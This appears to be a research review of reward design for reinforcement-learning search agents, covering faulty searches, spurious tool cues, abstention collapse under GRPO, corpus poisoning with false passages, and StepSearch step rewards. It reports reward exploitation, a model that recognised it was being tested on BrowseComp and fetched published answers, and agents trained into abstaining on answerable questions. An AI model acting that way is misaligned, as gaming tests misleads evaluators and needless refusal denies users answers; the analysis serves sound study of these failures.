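*Beyond Outcome Reward* analyses 3B and 7B Qwen agents trained only on an outcome reward, exact match. It sorts their faulty rollouts by three behaviours: answering without a search, repeating an identical query, and making an invalid search with broken tags or an empty query. A rollout can contain more than one of these.

For the 3B agent, 23.4% of rollouts on the seven question sets had at least one of these faults. Other figures in the paper imply a rate of about 11% for the 7B agent. The researchers compared these rollouts with the rest on two measures, exact match and recall, which here means that the retrieved text contains a reference answer:

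| Agent | Recall, faulty rollouts | Recall, other rollouts | Exact match, faulty rollouts | Exact match, other rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 43.2% | 64.5% | 19.8% | 52.0% |
| 7B | 37.4% | 67.9% | 17.4% | 56.9% |

The gaps are wide, but there are three reasons to interpret them cautiously. A rollout without a search retrieves nothing, so its recall is zero by definition. Hard questions may cause both repeated queries and wrong answers, in which case stopping the repetition wouldn't fix the answers. The 3B agent's exact-match figures are also inconsistent. With 23.4% of rollouts faulty, they imply an overall score of 44.5%, but the paper gives 36.0% elsewhere. If the 36.0% and the figure for faulty rollouts are right, the gap is about 21 points instead of 32.

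The three faults also don't account for most failed searches. Among the rollouts that never retrieved the answer, a third of the 3B agent's and a fifth of the 7B agent's contained one of them. In the rest, the agent made valid, distinct searches that didn't find the answer. Because the analysis covers only trained agents, we can't tell whether the exact-match reward created the faults or just failed to remove them.

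### Training the search before the answer

*Beyond Outcome Reward* proposes a remedy called DeSA, which splits training into two stages. In the first, the agent receives a reward of 1 if any retrieved passage contains a reference answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of its final answer. An agent that answers correctly from memory therefore gets no reward in this stage unless it also retrieves the answer. The second stage continues training the resulting model and returns to exact match as the reward.

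The 3B agent changed as follows, with all test questions pooled:

| 3B agent | Rollouts with a fault | Recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on exact match only | 23.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% |
| DeSA after the first stage | 14.6% | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| DeSA after the second stage | 7.0% | 64.5% | 40.3% |

Nearly half of the drop in faulty rollouts came in the second stage, when exact match was the only reward. So exact match alone doesn't always produce these faults. It seems to work much better on an agent that already searches well, perhaps because more of its correct answers come from good searches.

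Averaged over the seven question sets, exact match rose from 0.336 to 0.363 for the 3B model and from 0.396 to 0.418 for the 7B model, which the paper reports as relative gains of 8.0% and 5.6%. Much of the 3B gain came from the small Bamboogle set, where the score rose from 0.232 to 0.347. On NQ, the 3B model's score fell slightly, from 0.397 to 0.375.

The researchers also tried combining the recall and exact-match rewards with equal weight. This raised the 3B average to 0.350, about half the improvement from training in two stages. They argue that mixing the rewards confuses the agent. A simpler explanation is that the mixed reward still gives 0.5 for a correct answer with no search, which only the first stage of DeSA leaves unrewarded. It also gives 0.5 for a useful search followed by a wrong answer.

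Penalising the faults directly worked less well. Deducting 0.2 for faulty rollouts in the first stage brought the fault rate at the end of that stage to 5.1% instead of 14.6%, but recall grew more slowly and the final average was only 0.347. An agent can avoid repeated and invalid queries without finding more answers, so a low fault rate is a poor target on its own.

After about 50 training steps with the recall reward, exact match in the first stage fell abruptly while recall kept rising. The researchers describe this as the model exploiting the recall reward, but exact match may also have fallen simply because nothing in this stage rewards a correct final answer. Agents that moved to the second stage after the drop needed much more training to recover, and that training was less stable. Recovery was harder the longer the first stage had continued past the drop. The researchers therefore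 switch stages just before exact match starts to fall, which requires monitoring it even though it isn't part of the first-stage reward.

### Searching for the wrong reason

An agent can also learn to search when it doesn't need to. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B Qwen model to use web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions from NQ, which usually call for a search, and 500 mathematics problems from DeepMath, which usually call for Python.

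Yang and colleagues then planted a cue in all the factual questions and none of the mathematics problems, training a separate agent for each cue. One cue was a line naming an invented source ("WEB_INDEX_742"), another was the word "REFERENCE" as a tag, and a third was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. None of these cues indicates whether a question needs a search, but in training each one always appeared with questions where searching helped.

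For the test, they gave each agent mathematics problems in two versions, with the cue and without it. The table shows how often the agents searched:

| Cue | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Reference tag | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

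The largest effect is 39.2 percentage points, on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that wasn't used in training. When the agent's training questions had no cue, adding one at test time raised searching by at most 1.8 points.

The problem didn't always show in the final answers. With the invented source, accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the cue and 84.4% without it, so checking only the answers would have missed most of the change. With the answer-tag instruction, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%. That cue is the most realistic of the three, since ordinary search agents, including Search-R1, have a very similar instruction in their prompts.

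Yang and colleagues got a very different result from the reverse experiment, in which they put cues associated with programming, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, in the mathematics problems and then tested the agents on factual questions. Python use rose by at most 5.2 percentage points, compared with up to 5.3 points for agents trained without cues.

The likely reason is that the agent never learned to benefit from Python. During the 30 training steps, accuracy on held-out NQ questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%. On the factual questions, rollouts with a search tended to score higher than those without one, so the updates made searching more likely in prompts that contained the cue. Python calls may have brought no similar advantage on the mathematics problems, in which case training would not have linked them to a cue.

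The effect also depended on the cue's meaning. When Yang and colleagues put the programming cues in the factual questions, which the agent did learn to answer, needless searching rose by at most 3.5 points. The cue also had to be paired consistently with search questions. With the answer-tag instruction, the effect on DeepMath was 11.7 points when 80% of the cued training examples were search questions, but it disappeared at 70%.

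They conclude that agents pick up false cues for tools they have learned to use well. The experiment fits that conclusion, but it compares only two tools on two kinds of question, with one training run per condition. A stronger check would be to train on the mathematics problems until accuracy clearly improved, then repeat the test.

Yang and colleagues also tried a remedy, in which a small OpenAI model judges each tool call and deducts 0.5 if the call was unnecessary. A correct answer with two unnecessary calls therefore earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with none. The penalty reduced the effect of the cues to 0.3 points or less, and accuracy on cued problems recovered.

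The judge's instructions count a call as necessary only if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without the tool. That works well for arithmetic. On factual questions, it could penalise an agent for looking up something that a larger model knows, and so push the agent back to relying on its own weaker memory. The published results for this reward cover only the mathematics sets, so they don't show whether this happens.

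### Published answers on the live web

An agent searching the live web can find a test question posted with its answer, which a fixed Wikipedia corpus prevents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for this in Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of mostly medical questions. The agent retrieved the question and its answer together for nearly a quarter of MedMCQA, an older set that many exam-preparation sites reproduce. On the other five sets, their counts give rates between 1% and 8%.

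When the agent retrieved a leaked MedMCQA answer, it was right 97.5% of the time. The researchers estimate that leaks raised overall scores by up to 4%, assuming leaked and unleaked questions are equally hard. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, another medical question set, but it may not have relied on those pages.

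Developers have found similar cases in their own evaluations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that 11 of the model's BrowseComp solutions in a multi-agent test were unintended. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The Decoder describes a case in which the model worked out that it was being tested on BrowseComp and obtained the published answers.

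This evidence all comes from evaluation, and none of the reports traces the behaviour to a particular training reward. But an outcome reward would give a copied answer full credit, so training on public questions with live web access carries the same risk.

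## Guessing, stopping early and refusing to answer

Exact match gives an agent a reward of 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Suppose a question asks when William Randolph Hearst entered the publishing business, and the agent's searches have turned up nothing useful. If "1887" has a 5% chance of being right, answering has an expected reward of 0.05, while abstaining gets 0. Any guess with some chance of matching the reference has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

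Under GRPO, if a group contains a right guess, an abstention gets the same negative advantage as a wrong answer, so training discourages it. If no guess is right, the group gives no training signal. Training therefore never directly reinforces abstention.

### Fewer abstentions after training

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, compared Qwen2.5-7B with a ReSearch agent that other researchers had trained from it with a correctness reward. Both were prompted to write "I DON'T KNOW" if they couldn't solve the question. The original model did so on 18.75% of questions and the trained agent on 3.65%, while accuracy rose from 41.25% to 51.25%. These percentages fit a validation set of 80 questions, which would mean about 15 abstentions before training and 3 after. The trained agent answered about 12 more questions and got 8 more right, so some of the original model's abstentions may have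 been unnecessary.

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) ran a larger test with questions the agent should decline. For each multi-hop question, they deleted the passage stating the answer from the Wikipedia corpus, then queried the retriever for other passages that revealed the answer and deleted those too. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. Training it with the Search-R1 recipe, under a prompt that permitted abstention, reduced this to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps in three runs.

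The untrained model wasn't good at telling when evidence was missing, though. Every model in that test abstained only 5 to 10 points more often with the evidence deleted than with it intact, so the 7B model must also have declined around 40% of the questions it could have answered by searching. Some of those abstentions were reasonable, because the model often failed to retrieve the evidence. Still, much of what training removed was a general tendency to abstain. Llama-3.1-8B rarely abstained even before training, and its rate on deleted-evidence questions fell only from 5.0% to 2.8%.

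The prompt also affects how often an agent abstains. On questions whose evidence had been deleted, the released Search-R1 agent abstained 0.2% of the time with its own prompt, which doesn't mention abstaining, and 36.6% of the time with a prompt that does.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

A designer can make guessing costly by giving a right answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the agent's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns on average

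$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\times(-\lambda) = p(1+\lambda) - \lambda$$

This is greater than 0, the reward for abstaining, when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

| λ | Answering pays when *p* is above | Average reward at *p* = 10% | At *p* = 30% | At *p* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 20% | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.80 | −0.40 | 0.20 |

Exact match is the case λ = 0. A designer who wants answers only when the agent is at least 80% likely to be right needs λ = 4. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits the rule to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a recognition system should decline to classify an input.

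For a search agent, the rule covers only the final choice between answering and abstaining, after the agent has retrieved its passages. Another search might raise $p$ from 30% to 80%, which at λ = 1 would raise the best expected reward from 0 (by abstaining) to 0.6 (by answering). But abstaining without searching also earns 0, so an agent that can't yet search well can easily avoid negative rewards that way.

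### Copies of a false claim

An agent may guess when the evidence is missing. It can also stop too early when the evidence is available, because it has found a passage that states an answer. On the web, many pages may repeat a claim, while the source that would settle it appears only once.

Yang, Zeng and Li recreated this in the usual 2018 Wikipedia corpus with 1,114 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. A language model wrote short passages that stated a wrong answer without support, and the researchers added one, three or eight paraphrased copies per question. The agent could still retrieve the true source. In a control condition, the same passages gave the right answer, so their wording revealed little about which claim was true.

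One of the questions asks when the person who had William Flannery as an architect entered the publishing business. Flannery worked for Hearst, and Hearst's Wikipedia article gives 1887, but eight added copies gave 1890. Search-R1 searched once for Flannery, got three of the copies and answered 1890 without looking up Hearst.

The main measure is the share of an agent's correct answers on the clean corpus that then changed to the false claim. For Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and for Search-R1, one copy overturned 29–48% of correct answers and eight copies overturned 58–66%. With further base models and six more released agents, the range at eight copies was 58–73%. Larger models were no safer, as the 32B model switched to the false claim on 63% and the 7B model on 61%.

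Most of this weakness existed before reinforcement learning. Search-R1 gave in four to five percentage points more often than the 7B model it was trained from. The untrained model's rate is based on only the 200 or so questions, out of 1,114, that it answered correctly on the clean corpus, so five points is about ten questions, and Search-R1's rate covers a different set of questions. In other comparisons, exact-match training raised the rate at eight copies from 62.5% to 71.5% for a 3B Qwen model but lowered it from 70.0% to 66.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. These results don't fully support the paper's general claim that outcome rewards amplify the problem.

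The evidence for early stopping is clearer. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question on the clean corpus and about 1.9 with eight copies, whether the copies were true or false. True copies raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57% across the four models, and false ones lowered it to 5–9%. Stopping at the first stated answer is a sensible policy on an ordinary training corpus, because the passage is usually right and another search can't add to the reward once the answer is right.

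### Reaching the evidence

Yang, Zeng and Li then split the runs by whether the agent had retrieved the true source. The table covers questions that each agent answered correctly on the clean corpus. The third agent was trained with the λ reward.

| Agent | False copies | Retrieved the true source | False answer, source retrieved | False answer, source not retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 7B | 1 | 52.6% | 39.2% | 52.2% |
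| Untrained 7B | 8 | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% |
| Exact match | 1 | 72.0% | 27.0% | 56.8% |
| Exact match | 8 | 31.2% | 33.7% | 81.9% |
| λ reward | 1 | 65.4% | 31.2% | 66.3% |
| λ reward | 8 | 22.1% | 24.5% | 84.5% |

When the agent had retrieved the true source, eight copies misled it about as often as one. The extra copies led to more false answers by filling the three places in each set of results and causing the agent to stop searching, so most runs never retrieved the source. These figures imply that the exact-match agent's rate of false answers rose from 35% with one copy to 67% with eight. If it had still retrieved the source 72% of the time, the rate would have risen only to 47%.

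This limits what a filter on the results can do. With eight copies of a false passage, TrustRAG, which groups similar passages and removes suspected injections, cut the untrained model's rate of false answers from 58.8% to 22.8%. Accuracy rose only from 5.5% to 9.4%, because deleting a false passage doesn't fetch the true one. On the Hearst question, the filter removed the copies, which left the agent with nothing about Hearst, so it abstained.

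Poor weighing of evidence is still part of the problem, since agents give the false answer a quarter to a third of the time even when they have retrieved the true source. The runs that reached the source may also have involved easier questions, so a better test is to force the agent to keep searching. When the researchers made Search-R1 search at least three times and hid passages it had already seen, it retrieved the source for 29.5% of all questions instead of 13.3%. But its false answers fell only from 69.1% to 55.5%, and its accuracy reached only 11.0%. They report that agents forced to continue often searched for the false answer itself, and gave the answer in the eight copies even after retrieving the source.

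### How GRPO erases the price

Training with the λ reward, which seems to address guessing directly, can make an agent abstain too often. With λ = 0.1, an agent should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 9%, so it should rarely abstain. But when Yang, Zeng and Li trained an agent with this reward and standard GRPO, it was abstaining on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 steps.

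They trace this to the division by the group's standard deviation. Take a group of eight in which two rollouts abstain and six answer wrongly. The rewards are 0 twice and −λ six times, with a mean of −0.75λ and a standard deviation of 0.433λ. The advantages are

$$\hat{A}_{\text{abstain}} = \frac{0 + 0.75\lambda}{0.433\lambda} = 1.73 \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{-\lambda + 0.75\lambda}{0.433\lambda} = -0.58$$

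λ cancels. A penalty of 0.01 and a penalty of 100 produce the same update, and each abstention gets as large a push as the only right answer in a group of four.

The size of the penalty still matters in groups with a right answer. With one right answer, two abstentions and five wrong answers, each abstention has an advantage of −0.18 at λ = 0.1 and +0.71 at λ = 1. At the lower penalty, these groups mildly discourage abstention, as the designer intended, but groups with no right answer encourage it as strongly as they would at λ = 1. Such failed groups are common even on questions worth answering. If an agent has a 20% chance of being right, well above the 9% threshold, six independent answers will all be wrong 26% of the time.

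Che and colleagues found a related effect once abstention has become common. If seven rollouts abstain and one answers, GRPO gives the answer an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of λ. On average, this encourages answering only when $p$ is above 50%. In their tests on short factual questions, without a search engine, the push was the same for λ = 1, 4 and 9 when answers were rare. At λ = 0.1, the threshold rises from 9% to 50%, which probably helps keep an agent abstaining after failed groups have led it to start. At λ = 4.5, the threshold falls from 82% to 50%, so GRPO would encourage the agent to answer in cases where it should abstain.

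The proposed fix subtracts the group's mean but skips the division. In the failed group above, an abstention then has an advantage of 0.075 at λ = 0.1 and 0.75 at λ = 1. The right answer in the mixed group gets 0.94 at λ = 0.1. Yang, Zeng and Li trained agents this way at four values of λ, with an additional reward of 1 for abstaining when the evidence had been deleted. The abstention rate on deleted-evidence questions was 31.3% at λ = 0, 40.6% at 0.05, 42.2% at 0.1 and 44.9% at 0.2. Accuracy on the clean corpus fell from 24.7% to 20.9% at the higher values of λ.

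### Collapse without the division

Skipping the division may not be enough. Che and colleagues trained a 1.5B Qwen model with a method that only subtracts a baseline, using a mix of easy and hard questions on which answering everything lost reward on average. On 500 separate questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it still got 94–97% right.

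The hard questions caused the collapse. When the researchers removed the rewards for hard questions from the updates and left everything else the same, the model kept answering the easy ones. It uses the same parameters to decide whether to answer any question, so training it to abstain on hard questions also made it abstain on easy ones.

The KL term, which is supposed to hold a model near its starting point, didn't prevent this. Let $v$ be the model's internal score for answering and $\sigma(v)$ the resulting probability of answering. For a question it would get right with probability $q$, the push on $v$ is

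$$\sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))\,\big[(1+\lambda)q - \lambda - \beta(v - v_0)\big]$$

where $v_0$ is the original model's score and $\beta$ the strength of the KL term. As the probability of answering approaches zero, the factor in front does too, and it shrinks the reward's push and the KL term's pull together. The training log would give little warning, since an agent that goes from losing reward on average to abstaining on everything shows a reward rising to zero. In a single run, a 7B model stayed in this state for about 6,000 steps before it began answering again.

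The mixture was built to make answering everything a losing strategy, and the model didn't search, so the experiment shows a risk for search agents and not how often it occurs. *Abstention as an Action* also proposes a way round the problem. The model always answers and reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, and the operator withholds low-confidence answers only after training. With $Y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

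$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2$$

The second part rewards accurate confidence, but on its own it could be gamed. A model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports 0.3 earns 0.79 on average. It would earn 1 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0. Setting $\alpha$ above 1 removes this incentive. At $\alpha = 2$, the real attempt earns 1.39 on average and the wrong answer still earns 1. With this reward, the share of questions the 1.5B model answered with enough confidence rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The confidence values came from the model's internal state, so whether a model would learn to state its confidence reliably in words is unknown.

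### The EchoSpec remedy

EchoSpec's own training method starts with demonstrations, because reinforcement learning can't reward an agent for searching past the copies if it never does so. A 32B model solves training questions with a hint that names the chain of articles it needs. The researchers keep 3,582 well-grounded runs, remove the hints and train the smaller agent to imitate the runs. They then apply reinforcement learning with mean-centred advantages and λ = 0.1.

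In this second stage, a right answer earns 1 if the agent retrieved the true source and 0.25 if it didn't. Abstaining earns 1 if the evidence was deleted and 0 otherwise. The agent gets a separate bonus for retrieving the source and the articles leading to it. Because the bonus doesn't depend on the answer, it doesn't affect the choice between answering and abstaining.

The 9% threshold applies only when the agent has found the source. When it hasn't, a right answer earns a lower reward, which raises the threshold to 29%. Even that figure is correct only if the question is answerable, which the agent can't know. About one training rollout in eight has its evidence deleted. An agent that assumes those odds gives up an average reward of 0.125 by answering, so it needs a 64% chance of being right for answering to be the better choice. The method therefore encourages abstention far more than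 one would expect from λ = 0.1.

For the 7B Qwen agent, averaged over three runs, the false-answer rate at eight copies was 28.9%, about half the untrained model's 58.8%. It reached the true source in 25.8% of runs instead of 7.1%, and accuracy rose from 5.5% to 16.7%. The gains also held with two retrievers that the agent hadn't trained on. Removing parts of the method shows where they came from (the last two rows are single runs):

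| 7B agent | False answers, eight copies | Reached the source, eight copies | Abstained, evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 28.9% | 25.8% | 37.6% |
| Demonstrations only | 47.2% | 21.0% | 33.1% |
| λ = 0 | 29.3% | 28.7% | 20.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 69.4% | 9.4% | 32.5% |

The penalty for wrong answers affects whether the agent abstains but has almost no effect on the copies. Reinforcement learning with the λ reward but no demonstrations made the agent easier to mislead than the untrained model. Training on demonstrations produced most of the increase in searching, and reinforcement learning after that further reduced the number of false answers.

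On the seven ordinary question sets, 47.1% of the agent's answers were right, against 38.4% for Search-R1. But the agent abstained on about a quarter of the questions, so its exact match over all questions was 34.9%, lower than Search-R1's. Search-R1 got 77.9% of the declined questions wrong, so more than a fifth of the abstentions were on questions that an ordinary agent would have got right.

With eight copies, the agent still missed the true source in about three runs out of four. It gave in to 38.8% of false claims when they were written by a language model that hadn't written its training examples, compared with 19.0% otherwise. It also abstained on 37.6% of questions whose evidence had been deleted and 27.8% of those with the evidence intact. This gap of about 10 points is no larger than that of the untrained models, and the untrained 7B model abstained on more of the deleted-evidence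 questions. The Llama version did much better, abstaining on 52.5% and 25.0% respectively, though this was a single run.

### "I don't know" as a shortcut

A designer can give a small reward for abstaining and leave wrong answers at 0 instead of penalising them. *To Answer or to Abstain* tested this with a 7B search agent. With no reward for abstaining, an agent trained without demonstrations answered 49.3% of questions correctly. With a reward of 0.05, it abstained on 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly.

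A reward of 0.05 for abstaining should favor abstention only on questions where the agent's chance of answering correctly is below 5%. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so the size of this reward doesn't matter in groups without a right answer, just as the size of λ doesn't. An agent that hasn't yet learned to search produces many such groups. After initial training on 5,000 demonstrations, the agent abstained on only 23.9% of questions, even with a reward of 0.20.

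Liu and colleagues tried to close the shortcut by giving "I don't know" a reward of 0.5 only when no rollout in the group was right, but their 3B agent still fell back on it. Under this rule, the expected reward for abstaining rises as the agent abstains more often. If the other seven rollouts all attempt an answer, one of them may be right and cancel the reward for abstaining, so answering has the higher expected reward once $p$, the chance that an attempt is right, is above about 15%. If the other seven all abstain, abstaining is certain to earn 0.5, so answering is better only when $p$ is above 50%.

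Their method, BAPO, limits when the agent is rewarded for abstaining. Early in training, the reward is off unless abstentions fall below 5%. Once validation scores stop improving, it applies to all questions except those where the rollouts give many different answers, which the researchers take as a sign that the agent is still exploring.

| 3B agent | Abstained | Accuracy | Right when it answered |
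|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | – | 45.1% | 45.1% |
| 0.5 for every abstention | 53.1% | 30.6% | 62.4% |
| 0.5 only when the whole group fails | 35.2% | 37.8% | 56.0% |
| BAPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 52.8% |

The BAPO paper checked its agent's abstentions by giving the same questions to an agent trained only for correctness, with five attempts at each. At the 7B model size, that agent failed all five attempts on 76.7% of the questions that BAPO declined. It answered the other 23.3% correctly at least once.

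### Prices that vary with the question

*To Answer or to Abstain* sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question. The reward is $1 - p^{\gamma}$, where $p$ is how often an earlier version of the agent answered the question correctly and $\gamma$ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.2$, the reward is 0.45 if the earlier version was right 5% of the time and 0.02 if it was right 90% of the time. At this setting, answering has the higher expected reward when $p$ is above roughly 25%. The method also lowers the reward for abstaining when a batch contains more abstentions than expected, and raises it when there are fewer.

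With demonstrations and $\gamma = 0.2$, the varying reward lowered accuracy from 55.2% to 52.9% but raised the share of given answers that were right from 55.9% to 66.2%. The fixed reward of 0.20 did worse on both measures, at 48.8% and 64.9%. The varying reward also prevented the total collapse when training started without demonstrations.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the plain λ reward with λ = 1 and standard GRPO, and its models didn't learn to abstain on everything. These models read retrieved passages but don't search over several turns. With retrieval, a 7B Qwen model trained this way gave 14.6% wrong answers and 37.6% right answers, compared with 50.1% and 47.9% under a right-or-wrong reward. It declined 83% of questions on MuSiQue, the hardest set. Che and colleagues suggest that training avoided the collapse because GRPO's effective penalty is 1 anyway, and because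 answering everything may not have lost reward on the training questions.

*TIAR* (2026) criticises this reward for fixing the threshold at 50% on every question. Its alternative gives a reward of 1 for abstaining when all attempts at a question fail, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. But the average reward for answering is also 0 when half the attempts succeed, so the threshold is still 50%. The alternative only changes how strongly the reward favours the better choice on either side of that threshold.

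*Abstain-R1* (2026), which trains a model without search, ranks the same mistakes in the opposite order. On an answerable question, it penalises abstaining by 1 and does not penalise a wrong answer. On an unanswerable one, it gives a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, or 1 if the model also correctly explains what is missing. This encourages the model to recognise faulty questions, but also to guess when a sound question is too hard for it.

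Abstention learned in one setting may not carry over to another. Yang, Zeng and Li tested the released agent from *To Answer or to Abstain*, using its own prompt, on questions whose supporting evidence had been deleted. It never explicitly abstained in the set they audited. In 59.6% of those runs, it used all four searches it was allowed and requested a fifth. Raising the limit to eight increased the abstention rate to only about 0.5%.

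## Step rewards based on reference documents

An outcome reward gives every failed rollout 0, whether its searches were good or bad. Some question sets record which passages support each answer, so a program can compare these gold documents with what each search returned and reward the turn accordingly. *StepSearch* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) did this for agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It used PPO, which can take a reward at any token, so the reward for a search goes at the end of that search's turn.

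### Sub-questions and reference queries

StepSearch trains on MuSiQue, whose multi-hop questions come with a breakdown into single-hop sub-questions. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn each breakdown into coherent pairs of sub-questions and answers, and then write several search queries for each sub-question. They sent the queries to several sources, such as Google, Bing and the 2018 Wikipedia corpus, and kept a query only if at least half of the sources returned valid results. This produced about 60,000 reference queries. The training set has 19,000 questions.

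At the end of a rollout, the agent earns the F1 of its answer, or 0 if it broke the format or never searched. It also earns a search-key reward for writing queries that resemble the reference queries. If the agent wrote queries $q_1,\dots,q_T$, and sub-question $i$ of $M$ has reference queries $k_{i1}, k_{i2},\dots$, the reward is

$$r_{\text{key}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max_{j,\,t}\ F1(q_t, k_{ij})$$

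For each sub-question, the program finds the highest match score between any of the agent's queries and any reference query. It then averages these scores across sub-questions, multiplies the average by a fixed weight, and adds the result to the answer reward.

This reward depends on a query's wording, not on what the query retrieves. Suppose the only reference query for the second hop of the "Revenge" question is "Empire Distribution headquarters". If an agent searches for "where is Empire Distribution based", its query shares two words with the reference and scores 2 × 2 / (5 + 3) = 0.5, even if both queries return the same article. Extra queries never lower the score, because only the best match counts.

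### Information gain and the redundancy penalty

The step reward for turn $t$ is an information gain minus a redundancy penalty. To calculate the gain, the program compares each retrieved document with each gold document using TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives rare words more weight. The similarity ranges from 0, for no shared words, to 1.

Let $c_i^t$ be the highest similarity between gold document $i$ and any document retrieved in turn $t$, and let $m_i^{t-1}$ be the highest similarity reached in earlier turns, starting from 0. With $n$ gold documents, the gain is

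$$G^t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\left(c_i^t - m_i^{t-1},\, 0\right)$$

A turn therefore earns something only if it gets closer to a gold document than any earlier turn did. The penalty $P^t$ is the share of the turn's results that earlier turns already returned. "Information gain" here means coverage of the gold documents. Other methods, covered in the next section, measure it by the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

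For example, a question might have two gold documents, A and B, and the search engine might return three results per query. The agent's first search mostly finds A. The agent then repeats the same query. Its third query is new and finds most of B, but also returns one document the agent has already seen.

| Turn | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Gain | Repeated results | Penalty | Step reward |
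|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.03 |

The third search found the missing evidence but earned a slightly negative reward. PPO also credits a turn with the rewards that come after it, so training won't necessarily discourage this search. The search is worth making if it raises the expected F1 of the answer by more than 0.03. But if the agent will get the question wrong either way, it earns more by stopping after the first turn.

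The total penalty can also be much larger than the total gain. Each turn's gain on a gold document is the rise in the best similarity so far, so the gains over a rollout add up to the final best similarity, which is at most 1. Averaged over the gold documents, the total gain therefore can't exceed 1, however many searches the agent makes. In the example it is (0.8 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.75. The penalty can reach 1 in every turn after the first. An agent that sends the same query five times loses 4 points, which is more than it could earn from perfect searching and a perfect answer together, leaving aside the search-key reward.

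The reward favours searching less as the number of gold documents, n, grows. Finding one gold document perfectly adds at most 1/n to the gain, while one repeated result out of three always subtracts 0.33 from the reward. With four gold documents, a turn that finds a new one exactly but also returns one old document earns 0.25 − 0.33 = −0.08. The agent chooses its query but not what the retriever returns, so it may be penalised for a good search.

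### Results against other agents

Wang and colleagues tested their agents on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle. The table shows the published exact-match scores for the base models, averaged over the four datasets. The PPO and GRPO agents received only the F1 score of the final answer as their reward.

| Agent | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.194 | 0.355 |
| GRPO, answer reward only | 0.213 | 0.305 |
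| PPO, answer reward only | 0.179 | 0.322 |
| StepSearch | 0.294 | 0.362 |

The 3B agent improved a lot, and its score rose on every dataset. The 7B agent gained 4 points over PPO on average, but nearly two thirds of this came from 2WikiMultihopQA, where its score rose from 0.282 to 0.385. On HotpotQA it rose by less than one point. Wang and colleagues also report that StepSearch learned faster than plain PPO and answered in fewer rounds with shorter outputs. GRPO's reward tended to collapse at higher learning rates.

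StepSearch claims in its abstract to improve on other search agents trained by reinforcement learning by 11.2 points at 3B and 4.2 at 7B. In its table, the margin over Search-R1, the strongest of those agents at 7B, is less than one point. The 7B Search-R1 agent leads on HotpotQA, 0.432 to 0.380. Search-R1 was trained on HotpotQA and StepSearch on MuSiQue, so each had an advantage on its own dataset.

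The two agents also trained with different corpora. Search-R1 used the 2018 Wikipedia corpus, with the gaps described earlier, and StepSearch used a much smaller corpus built from MuSiQue itself, so some of StepSearch's lead over Search-R1 may not come from step rewards. The comparison with PPO and GRPO is more informative, although the StepSearch agent still had more to learn from, because its rewards used gold documents and GPT-4o's queries as well as the reference answers.

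A later version appeared at the EMNLP conference in November 2025 as *StepSearch* by Zheng, An and colleagues (2025). It keeps the formulas, the StepSearch scores and the headline improvements, but reports higher scores for ZeroSearch, one of the competing methods. On Bamboogle, for instance, the 7B base ZeroSearch agent's score rises from 0.258 to 0.417, much closer to StepSearch's 0.467. The conference's online archive also lists a second version of this paper, with no description of the changes.

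### Separating the gain from the penalty

To find out which rewards mattered, Wang and colleagues trained agents with some of the rewards left out. For the 3B agents, they started with the answer reward alone and added one part at a time. For the 7B agents, they started with the full set and removed one part at a time. The 7B agents in this table therefore all had the search-key reward, and the 3B agents did not. The scores are again exact match averaged over the four sets.

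| Step reward | 3B, no search-key reward | 7B, with search-key reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.180 | 0.324 |
| Penalty only | 0.190 | 0.340 |
| Gain only | 0.298 | 0.315 |
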